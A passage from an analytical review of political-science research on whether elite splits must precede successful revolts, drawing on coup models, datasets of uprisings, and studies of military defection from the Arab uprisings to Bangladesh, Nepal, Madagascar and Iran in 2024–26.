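A general who wants to remove a ruler has the same problem as a citizen who wants to protest. He will fail if he acts alone, and he can't safely ask his colleagues what they think. In *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'État*, Casper and Tyson (2014) model the two problems together. Each citizen knows a little about how weak the ruler is, and the size of a protest reflects their combined knowledge. Every general sees the protest and knows that the others have seen it.

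Casper and Tyson show that elites "overreact" to the public signal a protest sends. From a private report of the same quality, a general would learn only about the ruler, but from a public protest he also learns what his colleagues are probably thinking. He therefore gives the protest more weight than its information about the ruler deserves. In this model, insiders may have had private doubts for years, and the protest leads them to act on those doubts together.

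Later researchers tested the idea with data. *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* uses records of individual protests from 1951 to 2005 to study how protests influence coups. It argues that protests help plotters coordinate and make foreign governments less likely to punish them, and that these effects should be strongest when protests are peaceful or near the capital. Such data can show that coups tend to follow protests, but they are less good at ruling out that people protested because they had heard rumours of a plot.

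Crowds can also protect a ruler from insiders. In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin model citizens who may protest to restore a leader after a palace coup, as Venezuelans did for Hugo Chávez in 2002. Insiders who move against a ruler may also want to save the rest of the regime. A coup that follows mass protest is good evidence that revolt can divide an elite, but it may replace the president and leave the same generals in place.

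### Winning by numbers in the capital

Mark Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City* (2022) connects these arguments to a change in where revolutions happen. Many twentieth-century rebels fought from the countryside, where the army was weak. Revolt moved back to the cities as populations and governments concentrated there. Rebels in a capital are close to the ministries they want to paralyse, but also to the barracks. Beissinger argues that they have increasingly handled this danger by quickly filling central squares with as many people as possible instead of using guns. Their coalitions are broad and often agree on little except that the ruler must go.

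The range of people who join a revolt could matter as much as their number in dividing an elite. A crowd of 100,000 threatens a minister even if all of them are students, but it may also change his mind if it includes judges, shopkeepers and members of his family.

Beissinger does not think that crowds can divide the elite everywhere. In *The Evolving Study of Revolution* (2023), he complains that recent scholars, in their enthusiasm for choice and contingency, discarded what was useful in structural explanations along with what was wrong. Features of the government, the opposition and society make revolts more or less likely to occur and to succeed. He wants researchers to study how these features change the probabilities instead of looking for necessary and sufficient conditions.

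### Was the division there all along?

Structuralists can accept nearly all of this and still reply that crowds succeed only where the elite was already divided, even if the division was not yet visible. Eastern Europe's history supports this reply. Soviet troops crushed revolts in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, but stayed in their barracks in 1989. Hidden preferences may explain why the 1989 crowds grew so fast, but Moscow's decision not to use its troops does more to explain why they survived.

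Kuran's own formula allows for this. If the government can impose a penalty worth k on its opponents, a person's threshold rises from 1 − x to 1 − x + k/2. If a quarrel between two police chiefs then reduces k by 0.2, every threshold falls by 0.1, or one person in ten. That reduction is enough to bring all ten people in Monday's column of the table into the street. The cascade looks as spontaneous as Tuesday's, although the quarrel started it.

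For Iran, structuralists point to the Shah. He had cancer, which he kept secret, and he hesitated between force and concessions. Times Higher Education's *The Improbable Revolt*, a review of Kurzman's book, describes the view that his illness and his refusal to order widespread slaughter weakened the security forces. Kurzman thinks the uprising overwhelmed them, but according to Danny Reviews' *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*, he allows that the Shah's illness and poor leadership played a part. A sick and hesitant ruler is a weakness in the state, but not a split in the elite. Private doubts at the top are not a split either. If they counted as one, the structuralists' reply could never be proved wrong.

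If the structuralists mean open conflict that left some trace before the crowds grew large, dated records could separate the two accounts.

| Evidence | If the split came first | If the revolt caused the split |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and minutes from before the first large protest | Insiders were already blocking policy, plotting or refusing orders | Insiders were carrying out orders |
| What the insiders quarrelled about | An older matter, such as taxes or the succession | Whether to shoot or bargain with the protesters |
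| Which troops refused orders first | Units loyal to a disaffected faction, wherever they were stationed | Units that had faced the crowds most often |
| Jumps in turnout | After news of a quarrel at the top | Before any such news |

The answer probably differs between revolutions. In Portugal in 1974, a case Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) mention in their work on coups and democracy, officers overthrew a long-standing dictatorship and crowds came out to support them the same day. Iran looks more like the right-hand column. Troops obeyed in September, the army's troubles began in December, and the known disagreements that autumn were largely about how to handle the protests.

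The critics' evidence counts against the claim that an elite split has to come before a revolt. It would not refute the weaker claim that revolts need a split to win, since Iran's commanders did abandon the government before it fell. If the critics are right, people considering revolt may not have to wait for a split, because the revolt itself could cause one.

Memoirs are a poor guide to the order of events. After a revolution succeeds, people have good reason to say they always opposed the old regime, so memoirs will tend to show an elite that was divided from the start. Kurzman notes that even some of the Shah's advisers later claimed to have seen the revolution coming and bravely warned him.

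## How often revolts succeed without a split

Iran shows that a revolt can begin before the elite divides, but one country cannot show how often revolts succeed without a split. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues summarise the state-centred view behind their work in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010): "A united and administratively competent regime can defeat any insurgency". Several research groups have coded enough revolts to roughly check that claim.

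### Why fifty movements arose

Goodwin and Jasper followed their critique of political-opportunity theory with the collection *Contention in Context*. Its appendix, *Fifty Cases of Political Contention*, covers movements from the French peasant revolts of 1789 to the Taliban. For each movement, an analyst judged whether each of four kinds of opportunity had been clearly important. Elite divisions were important to 24 movements and elite allies also to 24, though not always the same ones. Wider access to politics was important to only 8, and declining repression to 7.

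Elite divisions mattered more often to rebellions than to other movements. The analysts classed 22 movements at least partly as rebellions. By a count from the table, divisions were important to 15 of these, compared with 9 of the other 28 movements. The seven rebellions in which divisions were not important were the Easter Rising in Dublin in 1916, the Shanghai workers' movements of 1966, the Soweto uprising of 1976, the Taliban, and the revolutions in Iran, East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

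The table is about why movements emerged, not why they succeeded, so it does not refute the claim that revolts need a split, even though the last three movements brought down governments. An American campaign over postpartum depression, for example, has a zero for elite allies even though, according to a note, it gained some elite support after it had emerged. East Germany's ruling party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, in October 1989, when the mass demonstrations were already under way. A split at that stage could have helped the revolution succeed without having helped it start.

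A zero also does not mean that the elite was united. The Taliban case has a zero, even though armed factions were fighting one another for control of Kabul when the movement appeared in 1994. The analyst evidently thought that these divisions did not explain the movement, though that judgment is debatable.

The verdicts also depend on who gave them. Kurzman judged Iran and found none of the four opportunities important. Goldstone judged three separate revolts within the French Revolution and found elite divisions important in all three. Both were applying views they had already defended in print, and most cases had only one analyst, so it is hard to know whether another would have agreed.

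### Thirty-six unarmed uprisings

In *Влияние раскола элит на успех невооруженных революционных выступлений начала XXI века*, Izhogin and Korotayev (2025) examined 36 unarmed uprisings between 2000 and 2013. They counted an uprising as successful if it overthrew the incumbent, whatever happened afterwards. They considered an elite split when some of its civilian or security members joined the protesters or stayed neutral.

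They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that Charles Ragin invented in the 1980s and that suits samples too small for ordinary statistics. The researcher answers the same yes-or-no questions about every case. Izhogin and Korotayev asked eight:

- whether the protesters were diverse in their social background, in their politics, and in their ethnicity, religion or region (three questions);
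- whether foreigners supported the government, and whether they supported the protesters (two questions);
- whether civilian elites defected, and whether security elites did (two questions);
- whether at least 100,000 people took part at the peak.

Software then looks for combinations of answers shared only by successful uprisings and removes any answer that makes no difference to the outcome. For example, if uprisings with both kinds of defection succeed whether crowds are large or small, the software drops crowd size from that combination. The result is a list of routes to success, each sufficient within the sample. A condition is necessary only if it appears in every route.

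Counting from their table of cases gives these results:

| Who defected | Uprisings | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and security elites | 12 | 12 |
| Security elites only | 5 | 4 |
| Civilian elites only | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 15 | 4 |

Izhogin and Korotayev conclude that a double split is sufficient for success but not necessary. They also consider their hypothesis that security elites matter more than civilian ones "more or less" confirmed. The figures fit that hypothesis, but the sample is very small, with only nine revolts that had a single split, five of which succeeded. If those five successes had been distributed at random among the nine, revolts with security defections would have succeeded at least this often about one time in six.

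The perfect record of double splits is weaker evidence than it seems, because in some of these cases the defection and the success were the same event. The Thai army removed Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006, and the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013. When generals overthrow a government, their defection leads to its fall by definition. Venezuela in 2002 is an even stranger case, because the "incumbent" whom Chávez's supporters overthrew had taken power in a coup about two days earlier.

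Uprisings with politically diverse participants did equally well. All 12 succeeded, compared with 9 of the other 24, and Izhogin and Korotayev rate this factor close in strength to the double split. But all 12 also had at least one kind of defection, and seven had both, so the data cannot show whether a broad coalition would succeed against a united elite.

The software still lists a broad coalition as sufficient by itself. Eight yes-or-no questions allow 256 combinations, and 36 cases can cover only a small fraction of them. To produce a short formula, the software can treat some unobserved combinations as successes. A broad coalition against a united elite is one of these.

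Turkey's Gezi Park protests of 2013 might have provided the missing test, a broad coalition facing a united elite. They brought together secular nationalists, socialists, Kurds, devout Muslims and rival football fans, yet Izhogin and Korotayev's table lists the protesters as not politically diverse. If that classification is wrong, the sample does contain such a case, and the coalition lost.

Broad coalitions may also have caused some of the defections. All 12 broad uprisings had at least one defection, compared with 9 of the 24 narrower ones. This fits the critics' argument that a varied crowd can divide an elite. It would also fit if opposition parties agreed to work together only after they saw officials abandoning the government.

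### Four successes without a split

The four successes with neither kind of defection matter most, because each is a possible exception to the claim that a split is necessary. They are Haiti in 2004, Bangladesh in 2006–08, Thailand in 2008 and Ivory Coast in 2010–11.

In Haiti, months of street protest against President Jean-Bertrand Aristide gave way to an armed revolt in February 2004. Rebels led partly by former soldiers and police officers seized much of the north and threatened the capital. Aristide had disbanded the army in 1995, so he had only a weak police force to stop them. He left on an American plane on 29 February, and US Marines began arriving the same day. He said that the United States had kidnapped him, while American officials said that he had resigned. On either account, armed rebels and a foreign power played large parts in his fall. The revolt may well have succeeded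 without an elite split, but it faced a state that could barely defend itself.

Ivory Coast fits the category even less well, because its ruling elite was deeply divided. President Laurent Gbagbo lost an election in 2010 and refused to leave office. For months he and the winner, Alassane Ouattara, both claimed to be president, and each had an army. Forces loyal to Ouattara advanced from the north, French and UN helicopters attacked Gbagbo's heavy weapons, and Ouattara's side captured Gbagbo in April 2011. Many of Ouattara's fighters came from a rebellion that had divided the country years earlier. Goldstone and colleagues date the country's civil conflict from September 2002.

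In Bangladesh, opposition parties held strikes and blockades against an election planned for January 2007, which they expected the outgoing ruling party to rig. On 11 January the army pressed the president to declare an emergency, call off the election and hand power to a new caretaker government. Because soldiers forced the change, this looks like a defection by the security elite. The protesters got the fair election they wanted almost two years later.

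Thai protesters occupied the prime minister's offices in August 2008 and Bangkok's airports in November. The army chief publicly urged the prime minister, Somchai Wongsawat, to call an election, and the army did not clear the airports. On 2 December the Constitutional Court dissolved the ruling party and banned Somchai from politics. A faction of his former allies then helped elect the opposition leader as prime minister. The army's neutrality was a split by Izhogin and Korotayev's own definition, and judges and members of parliament also turned against the government.

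So none of the four is a clear case of an unarmed crowd defeating a united elite. Excluding Haiti and Ivory Coast as armed conflicts, and moving Bangladesh and Thailand to the group with a security defection, leaves 11 uprisings without any split, none of which succeeded.

The failures should be rechecked as well as the successes. Izhogin and Korotayev recorded no defection in Iran's failed Green Movement of 2009, but its leaders included a former prime minister and a former speaker of parliament. They also recorded no split in Thailand's failed uprising of 2010, although an army general sided openly with the protesters until a sniper shot him. Moving these two cases as well leaves nine uprisings without a split, none of which succeeded, and 13 with a single split, seven of which succeeded.

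These corrections make a split look more necessary than Izhogin and Korotayev concluded, and a single split look less reliable. But nine failures is a small sample. Even if revolts against a united elite had a 28 per cent chance of success, nine in a row would fail about one time in twenty. Knowing the outcome can also bias the rechecking, since a determined reader can find a defection in almost any successful revolt.

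### Hundreds of campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth used a much larger sample of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each sought a major political change, usually a new regime, the end of a foreign occupation, or secession. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders within the security forces as defection.

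About 48 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of the successful violent ones succeeded without a major defection by the security forces, so a revolt can succeed without a mutiny. Successful revolts may still need some division among elites, because Stephan and Chenoweth did not measure defection by civilians. They note that civilian officials can change sides when the security forces do not, as happened in many of the revolutions of 1989.

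Defections had no statistically significant effect on the success of violent campaigns, which can also win by defeating a loyal army in battle. Stephan and Chenoweth report that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a nonviolent campaign without defections had a 20 per cent chance of success, its odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 11.5 to 1, or a 92 per cent chance. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so its exact size means little.

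The 36 unarmed uprisings also provide only limited evidence about armed revolt because, according to Korotayev and colleagues, armed and unarmed revolutions have significantly different causes, structures and consequences.

Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but their test found no significant difference. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) describes the evidence on this question as limited and mixed, partly because researchers have lumped together different kinds of disloyalty.

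All these samples probably leave out many failures. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that they could not include campaigns that governments crushed early. Izhogin and Korotayev chose uprisings with enough information for analysis, and 58 per cent of them succeeded, even though Chenoweth and Shay found in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had declined since 2001. A united government is presumably good at crushing protests before anyone abroad notices them. If so, revolts against united elites fail even more often than the samples suggest.

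### When the defection happened

None of these figures shows that the split came first. Stephan and Chenoweth counted any large defection up to the end of a campaign, and they say that their design cannot establish causes because it ignores the order of events. Izhogin and Korotayev took their defection data from a newer version of the same dataset. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, the article that introduced this version, says that it records the behaviour of regime elites year by year. Yearly records can help show the order of events in a struggle that lasts a decade, but not in one as short as the Egyptian uprising of 2011, which brought down President Hosni Mubarak in eighteen days.

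A researcher who records civilian defection with a single yes-or-no question would enter "yes" both when it helped a revolt succeed and when it came too late to affect the outcome. In one hypothetical ten-week uprising, the interior minister resigns in the first week, the police stop making arrests, and the crowds grow until the president leaves, as structural theories predict. In another of the same length, crowds fill the capital for nine weeks under a united government, and the minister resigns an hour after the president's plane has taken off.

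The problem is serious enough to undermine the most striking result in the 36 cases. Suppose that crowd size alone decided whether governments fell, and that officials changed sides only once they were sure of the result. Defections would then have no effect on the outcome, yet every uprising with defections would succeed and most of those without any would fail, which is roughly the pattern in the table of 36 uprisings.

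The real world cannot be quite like this, because some officials abandon governments that survive. Izhogin and Korotayev recorded a single split in each of four failed uprisings: Syria and Bahrain in 2011, Sudan in 2011–13 and the Philippines in May 2001. The defectors in those countries were not simply joining the winners. But four cases cannot show how many of the other defections came early enough to affect the outcome.

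The size of a campaign also does not show whether mass participation or defection came first. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a summary of the later book by Chenoweth and Stephan, Levine reports that members of the security forces defected in 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns. Large crowds may have won the soldiers over, or people may have joined because the soldiers had already stopped shooting.

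### Divisions measured two years ahead

One way to avoid the problem is to measure division before the trouble starts. Goldstone and colleagues did this in their forecasting model, which covers all countries with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. They matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three countries from the same region that were stable at the time, and compared conditions two years before the outbreak. Four factors distinguished the unstable countries from the stable ones with over 80 per cent accuracy: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority.

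The type of regime mattered most. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy with "factionalism", in which sharply polarised blocs compete for national power and refuse to compromise. Its odds of instability were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy.

That figure overstates the effect of division because it combines factionalism with partial democracy. Partial democracies without factionalism had about six times the odds of full autocracies. Dividing one figure by the other suggests factionalism multiplied the odds by about six. This is still a large effect, and the researchers measured the division well before the outbreak.

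The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the measure of factionalism partly reflects low-level violence, such as the intimidation of voters, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence to the model, the effect of factionalism barely changed. This answers Vreeland's objection well, but politicians may also form hostile blocs because they already see a conflict coming.

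Even countries that the model rates as high risk rarely have an outbreak in any given year. Goldstone and colleagues tested it on the decade from 1995 to 2004, giving each country a risk score for every year. The riskiest fifth of these scores included 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but also 233 cases without one, so only about 7 per cent of the warnings were followed by an outbreak that year. But almost half of the countries that entered the riskiest tenth had an outbreak within five years.

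Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power peaked in the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it. It did relatively badly in later years, only partly because of the Arab uprisings of 2011. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time, and warn against treating successful predictions as proof of a theory about causes.

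Even a perfect forecast of instability would not predict successful revolt. Goldstone and colleagues counted civil wars that the government won and coups against democracies as instability. They left out peaceful transitions to democracy, including several in Eastern Europe after the Cold War, so their data omit some of the best-known victories of unarmed crowds.

Their measure also works poorly for closed regimes. It distinguishes factional from non-factional politics only in partial democracies, where parties compete openly. If members of a politburo or royal court quarreled, the country would still be classed as a full autocracy, the group with which they compare riskier regimes. The Shah's Iran, a monarchy with a single legal party from 1975, fits their description of a full autocracy, and they date its instability from October 1977.

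## Why the conduct of soldiers decides many uprisings

Soldiers or police defected in 16 of the 21 successful uprisings in Izhogin and Korotayev's sample. Katharine Chorley had already argued in *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943) that revolts do not defeat an intact army that the government can use fully. Skocpol used Chorley's work to explain the French army's behaviour. The Spectator's review, *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), welcomed the book as pioneering sociology, but later scholars paid it little attention. Goodwin (2015), in *Armies and the Art of Revolution Revisited*, calls it a "neglected classic".

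Chorley's thesis has two conditions, that the army is intact and that the government uses it to the full, and a revolt may succeed if either fails. An army that mutinies, deserts or splits is no longer intact. A government may also hold back an intact army. British troops didn't mutiny in Ireland in 1919–21, but the government in London was unwilling to wage all-out war there and eventually negotiated. If "to the full" just means "well enough to win", however, the thesis is true by definition.

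Kraemer (2014), in *Dealing With Military Defectors*, traces the strategy of nonviolent resistance to Gene Sharp's idea that rulers get their power from the cooperation and obedience of their citizens. A government can often do without the cooperation of most citizens, but not of the people who use force for it. A president who wants to clear a square needs a general to give the order, officers to pass it on, drivers to bring the troops and several hundred people willing to shoot, and any of them can refuse. A government that needs many people to use force therefore depends on their consent, even if they give it only for pay or out of fear.

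### Fourteen rebellions and six Arab uprisings

In *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* (1974), the sociologist Diana Russell compared seven rebellions that succeeded (Afghanistan in 1929, Albania in 1924, Bolivia in 1952, Brazil in 1930, China in 1949, Cuba in 1959 and Mexico in 1911) with seven that failed (Austria and Spain in 1934, Burma in 1953, Colombia in 1948, Cuba in 1912, Honduras in 1933 and Italy in 1914). According to Fitch's *More on the Military in Politics*, she concluded that the critical difference was whether the armed forces were willing to fight for the regime.

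Russell asked why Cuba had a revolution and South Africa did not, although she rated South Africa's government as more repressive. Her answer was that white South African soldiers would fight for apartheid, while Cuban soldiers were reluctant to fight for the dictator Fulgencio Batista.

Fitch thought the evidence rather slim. Russell relied on other people's histories and on complicated formulas for measuring disloyalty. Also, many Nationalist units in China changed sides in 1948–49, when the Communists were already winning the war, so their disloyalty was partly a result of defeat.

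Guerrilla victories are the main exception to Chorley's thesis. Beissinger's *Location and Rebellion* notes that some scholars attribute revolutions to states' inability to reach all of their territory, which leaves zones where rebels can operate freely. There, rebels can train and arm until they can beat the army in battle. Nicaragua's National Guard mostly fought for the dictator Somoza until he fled in July 1979, then collapsed within days. In Ethiopia, rebels had defeated one of Africa's largest armies by 1991. The thesis applies best to unarmed crowds in a capital, because they cannot defeat an army in battle.

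*The Role of the Military* (Barany, 2011) compares the six countries with the most bloodshed in the Arab uprisings of 2011. Barany points out that all six regimes ordered their forces to suppress the protests, with lethal force if necessary, but their regular armies responded differently. This counts against some commentators' suggestion that rulers survived if they were willing to kill.

| Response of the regular army | Countries | What followed |
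|---|---|---|
| Abandoned the ruler | Tunisia, Egypt | Both presidents fell within a month of the first protests |
| Split | Libya, Yemen | Fighting broke out. Qadhafi lost his capital in August 2011 after months of NATO bombing, and Saleh left office in 2012 under a deal that Gulf states had brokered |
| Fired on the protesters | Bahrain, Syria | Bahrain's monarchy survived, and Assad held on in Syria until December 2024 |

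Barany opens by claiming that revolutions need the support of most of the armed forces, but ends by saying that they need at least the army's acquiescence. The second claim is easier to defend, because a government with no other forces to use against an uprising can fall if its soldiers stay in their barracks.

### Why soldiers refuse

In *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change*, Tófalvi (2013) uses an economic theory of organisations to distinguish two kinds of loyalty. Vertical loyalty is between soldiers and their superiors, who offer pay, promotion and protection in return for obedience. Horizontal loyalty is between soldiers, for instance those from the same region or ethnic group. Tófalvi argues that disloyalty becomes more likely when horizontal loyalties, or outside ties such as family, outweigh vertical ones.

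Conscription should therefore matter, since conscripts come from the general population and soon return to it. Barany's *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* (2013) lists revolts that succeeded against conscript armies in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine, Lebanon, Kyrgyzstan, Tunisia and Egypt, and revolts that failed against professional ones in Burma, Zimbabwe, Iran and Bahrain, which seems to support this. Two countries complicate the pattern. Iran has conscription, but in 2009 it relied heavily on the police and the Basij, a volunteer militia. Syria also drafted its soldiers, and Barany leaves it off the list.

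Protesters seem to believe that conscripts are on their side. In *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, Cebul and Grewal (2022) ran an online survey during Algeria's mass protests of 2019 and reminded some respondents that the army consists largely of conscripts. The reminder made people expect less repression and say they were more willing to protest. Respondents thought officers might want to defend the regime but ordinary soldiers would resist. In data from 1945 to 2013, Cebul and Grewal also found that a nonviolent campaign was about twice as likely to begin in a given year in countries with conscription as in those without it.

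In *Divided loyalty*, Margulies and Johnson (2025) studied more than 36,000 daily protest events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015. They found no evidence that conscription made soldiers less likely to use violence, and governments with conscription were more likely to send soldiers against protesters.

Both findings could be true. Most of those 36,000 events were presumably ordinary protests, which gave soldiers little reason to risk a court martial. Rulers can also choose which units to send. People may overestimate conscripts' sympathy and still benefit, because that belief brings out bigger crowds. For now, there is better evidence that conscription encourages protesters than that it restrains soldiers.

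Soldiers' grievances over pay and status can matter as much as their ties to the crowd. Tunisia's president, Ben Ali, kept the army small and modestly funded while the Interior Ministry's security agencies got more money and influence. In Barany's account, the army chief, General Rachid Ammar, rejected an order to support those agencies and placed his men between them and the protesters. Later accounts have questioned whether Ammar received such an order, but the army did not try to save Ben Ali.

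Egypt's generals had much more to lose. They ran businesses in sectors from farming to tourism and received $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. Yet after hedging for more than two weeks, they pushed Mubarak out. Barany explains this partly by their contempt for the president's son Gamal, a businessman who seemed likely to succeed him, and their resentment of a police and security apparatus of perhaps 1.4 million people. They also had reason to doubt that their conscripts would obey orders to shoot. Good pay evidently does not guarantee loyalty if officers think they are losing influence.

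Officers also consider what will happen to them after an uprising. Bellin, in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, argues that armies with predictable careers and promotion on merit are more willing to give up power, because their officers expect the army to outlast the ruler. Officers who owe their posts to family or favour may expect reform to ruin them. She also separates the will to repress from the capacity. South Korea's rulers were able to repress in 1987 but lacked the will, while Benin's were willing in 1989 but lacked the capacity. Several African governments of that period could no longer pay their soldiers.

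Soldiers with good reason to resent a government may still obey it if they expect it to survive, because failed mutinies are severely punished. Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, therefore singles out two causes from a list of ten: whether troops benefit from the regime, and whether they think it is fragile. She argues that foreign governments affect this perception of fragility by backing the opposition or by sending the ruler troops. Whether soldiers refuse orders thus depends partly on their expectations, much as Kuran described for protesters.

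An order to kill unarmed people can force soldiers to act on these doubts. On 18 March 2011, Yemeni security forces killed 52 protesters. General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, a longtime ally of President Saleh and a member of his tribe, then defected, and a dozen other generals joined him. In Libya, captured soldiers said their officers had told them they were going to fight foreign-inspired terrorists. The lie suggests the officers did not trust their men to fire on fellow Libyans.

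How soldiers refuse depends on the kind of revolt and on their rank. Dahl and colleagues found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw support, while violent ones made them more likely to desert or change sides. Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, stress that officers and ordinary soldiers have different interests and constraints. Rank matters for the thesis about elites because only defections near the top count as an elite split.

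### How Bahrain kept its soldiers loyal, and what such methods cost

Bahrain's uprising began on 14 February 2011, mainly among the Shia, who make up between 60 and 75 per cent of the population by Barany's estimate. The royal family and the army are Sunni. The government has no conscription because it does not want to arm and train Shia. Its soldiers therefore had few relatives in the crowds and had reason to fear for their position if the crowds won. They began shooting protesters within days.

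Recruiting from one group in this way has drawbacks. Bahrain has only about 1.2 million people, and excluding most of its citizens from the army makes qualified recruits scarce. Sunnis can often earn more elsewhere, so the government hires officers and sergeants from abroad. The exclusion also gives the Shia another reason to revolt.

In March 2011, about a thousand Saudi soldiers and five hundred police from the United Arab Emirates crossed the causeway into Bahrain. According to Nepstad's theory, such help should make troops more loyal by persuading them that the regime will survive. Barany thinks it probably didn't affect the loyalty of Bahrain's commanders, which was already firm, and only made their work easier. The timing supports Barany's view, since Bahraini soldiers had already fired on protesters in February. Foreign troops also make a ruler dependent on whoever sends them, as East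 European communists discovered when Moscow kept its soldiers in their barracks in 1989.

Like several other Gulf monarchies, Bahrain has security agencies that compete with the army. These agencies provide commands for members of the ruling family and make it harder for any one force to seize power. But parallel forces can create the disloyalty they are supposed to prevent. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a privileged guard regiment that the regular army deeply resented, and army and police officers overthrew him in 1966. In Ethiopia, the emperor's own Imperial Guard attempted a coup in 1960.

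Larger studies support this. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, finds that security forces are more likely to defect during an uprising if the ruler has used a broad set of measures to protect himself from them. Dworschak, in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, adds that the effect depends heavily on why the ruler divided the forces, whether to let units specialise or to play them off against one another. A measure that protects a ruler against a coup may thus leave him more exposed to a revolt. Bahrain may have escaped this problem because its forces, though they competed, shared a fear of the Shia majority.

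Shared guilt mattered more in Syria. In 1982 the army killed thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, in the city of Hama. Barany argued in 2011 that the army was very unlikely to change sides because of this record and the privileges of its officers, who came largely from the president's Alawite minority. Officers who expect no mercy from the opposition have a strong reason to go on fighting. But the government can then hardly offer a compromise, because its own commanders would fear prosecution or revenge. When Chile's junta gave up power in 1990, one of its main conditions was immunity for past abuses.

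Shared guilt can keep commanders loyal because they fear revenge, but that fear may not make their men fight. When Syrian rebels attacked in late November 2024, many badly paid soldiers left their posts, Assad's foreign allies gave him little help, and he fled within two weeks. Barany had been right about the high command, which never joined the rebels, but money and foreign backing, two of the supports that Bellin had listed, were running out.

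### Bangladesh, Nepal, Madagascar and Iran

In Bangladesh, students began protesting in July 2024 against quotas for government jobs. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 15 July and 5 August, most of them shot by the security forces. On the night of 4 August, the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and his generals decided that their troops would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India the next day. No senior minister had openly broken with her, and the general was related to her by marriage.

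Pressure from the UN may have influenced the generals. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in 2025 that the UN had warned the army it might lose its role in peacekeeping missions, which bring soldiers extra pay, if it joined in the repression. The army said it knew of no direct warning.

Nepal's government fell even faster. On 8 September 2025, police killed 19 people at protests against corruption and a ban on social media. The home minister resigned that evening. The next day other ministers resigned, crowds burned the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli stepped down. The police had obeyed orders to shoot, but the army did not use its full force to save the government. It took control of the streets only after Oli had resigned. Civilian leaders split before the government fell, but over the killings, so the revolt had caused the division.

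Madagascar's protests began on 25 September 2025 over water and power cuts. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his cabinet four days later as a concession to the protesters, not because his ministers had revolted. The decisive break came on 11 October, when soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT urged others to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowds in the capital. Rajoelina left the country. Parliament impeached him on 14 October, and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power the same day. CAPSAT had also helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

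The mutineers in Madagascar were mid-ranking officers and soldiers, so the first important defection came from below the ruling elite. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*, a study of 36 successful revolts since 1945, argues that democracy is less likely to follow when the army plays a larger and more open role. The result in Madagascar also illustrates this pattern.

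Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their businesses as the currency collapsed. The protests spread across the country, and on 8 and 9 January 2026 the security forces shot protesters in many cities while the government cut off the internet. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more. No major unit or senior commander openly refused orders. President Masoud Pezeshkian at first spoke of listening to legitimate demands, while Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader at the time, called for putting rioters in their place. They disagreed over policy, but Pezeshkian went on to support the crackdown.

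These four cases fit Chorley's thesis fairly well. The three governments that fell had lost the use of at least part of their army, and the one that kept its forces together survived the protests. The cases fit the theory of conscription badly, because Bangladesh and Nepal have volunteer armies and Iran drafts its young men. They also give little support to the idea that civilian leaders must split before a revolt begins, since none of the four governments was openly breaking apart when the protests started.

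Iran also shows that a government may need the consent of only a small share of its people. The Iranian government needed enough members of the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij and the police to keep shooting for two days, but it did not need the support of most Iranians, or even of most of its conscripts. The forces it relied on still numbered many thousands of people, and a government could do without them only if machines could use force in their place.

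## How long united ruling groups last, and what ends them

If revolts seldom succeed against a united elite, governments whose elites stay united should last longer than others. Nobody can measure unity directly across hundreds of governments, so political scientists have compared types of dictatorship instead. They have reason to think some types are unusually united, such as dictatorships that came to power through a social revolution.

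### Dictatorships born of revolution

Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) compared 355 authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*. They drew on data from *Autocratic Breakdown* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014), in which a regime ends when the basic rules about who belongs to the leading group change, so a dictator can die or lose his post without ending the regime. They classed a regime as revolutionary if a mass movement from outside the state had overthrown the old order by force, rebuilt the state and tried to transform society. Twenty regimes met this test, from Mexico's in 1915 to Rwanda's in 1994.

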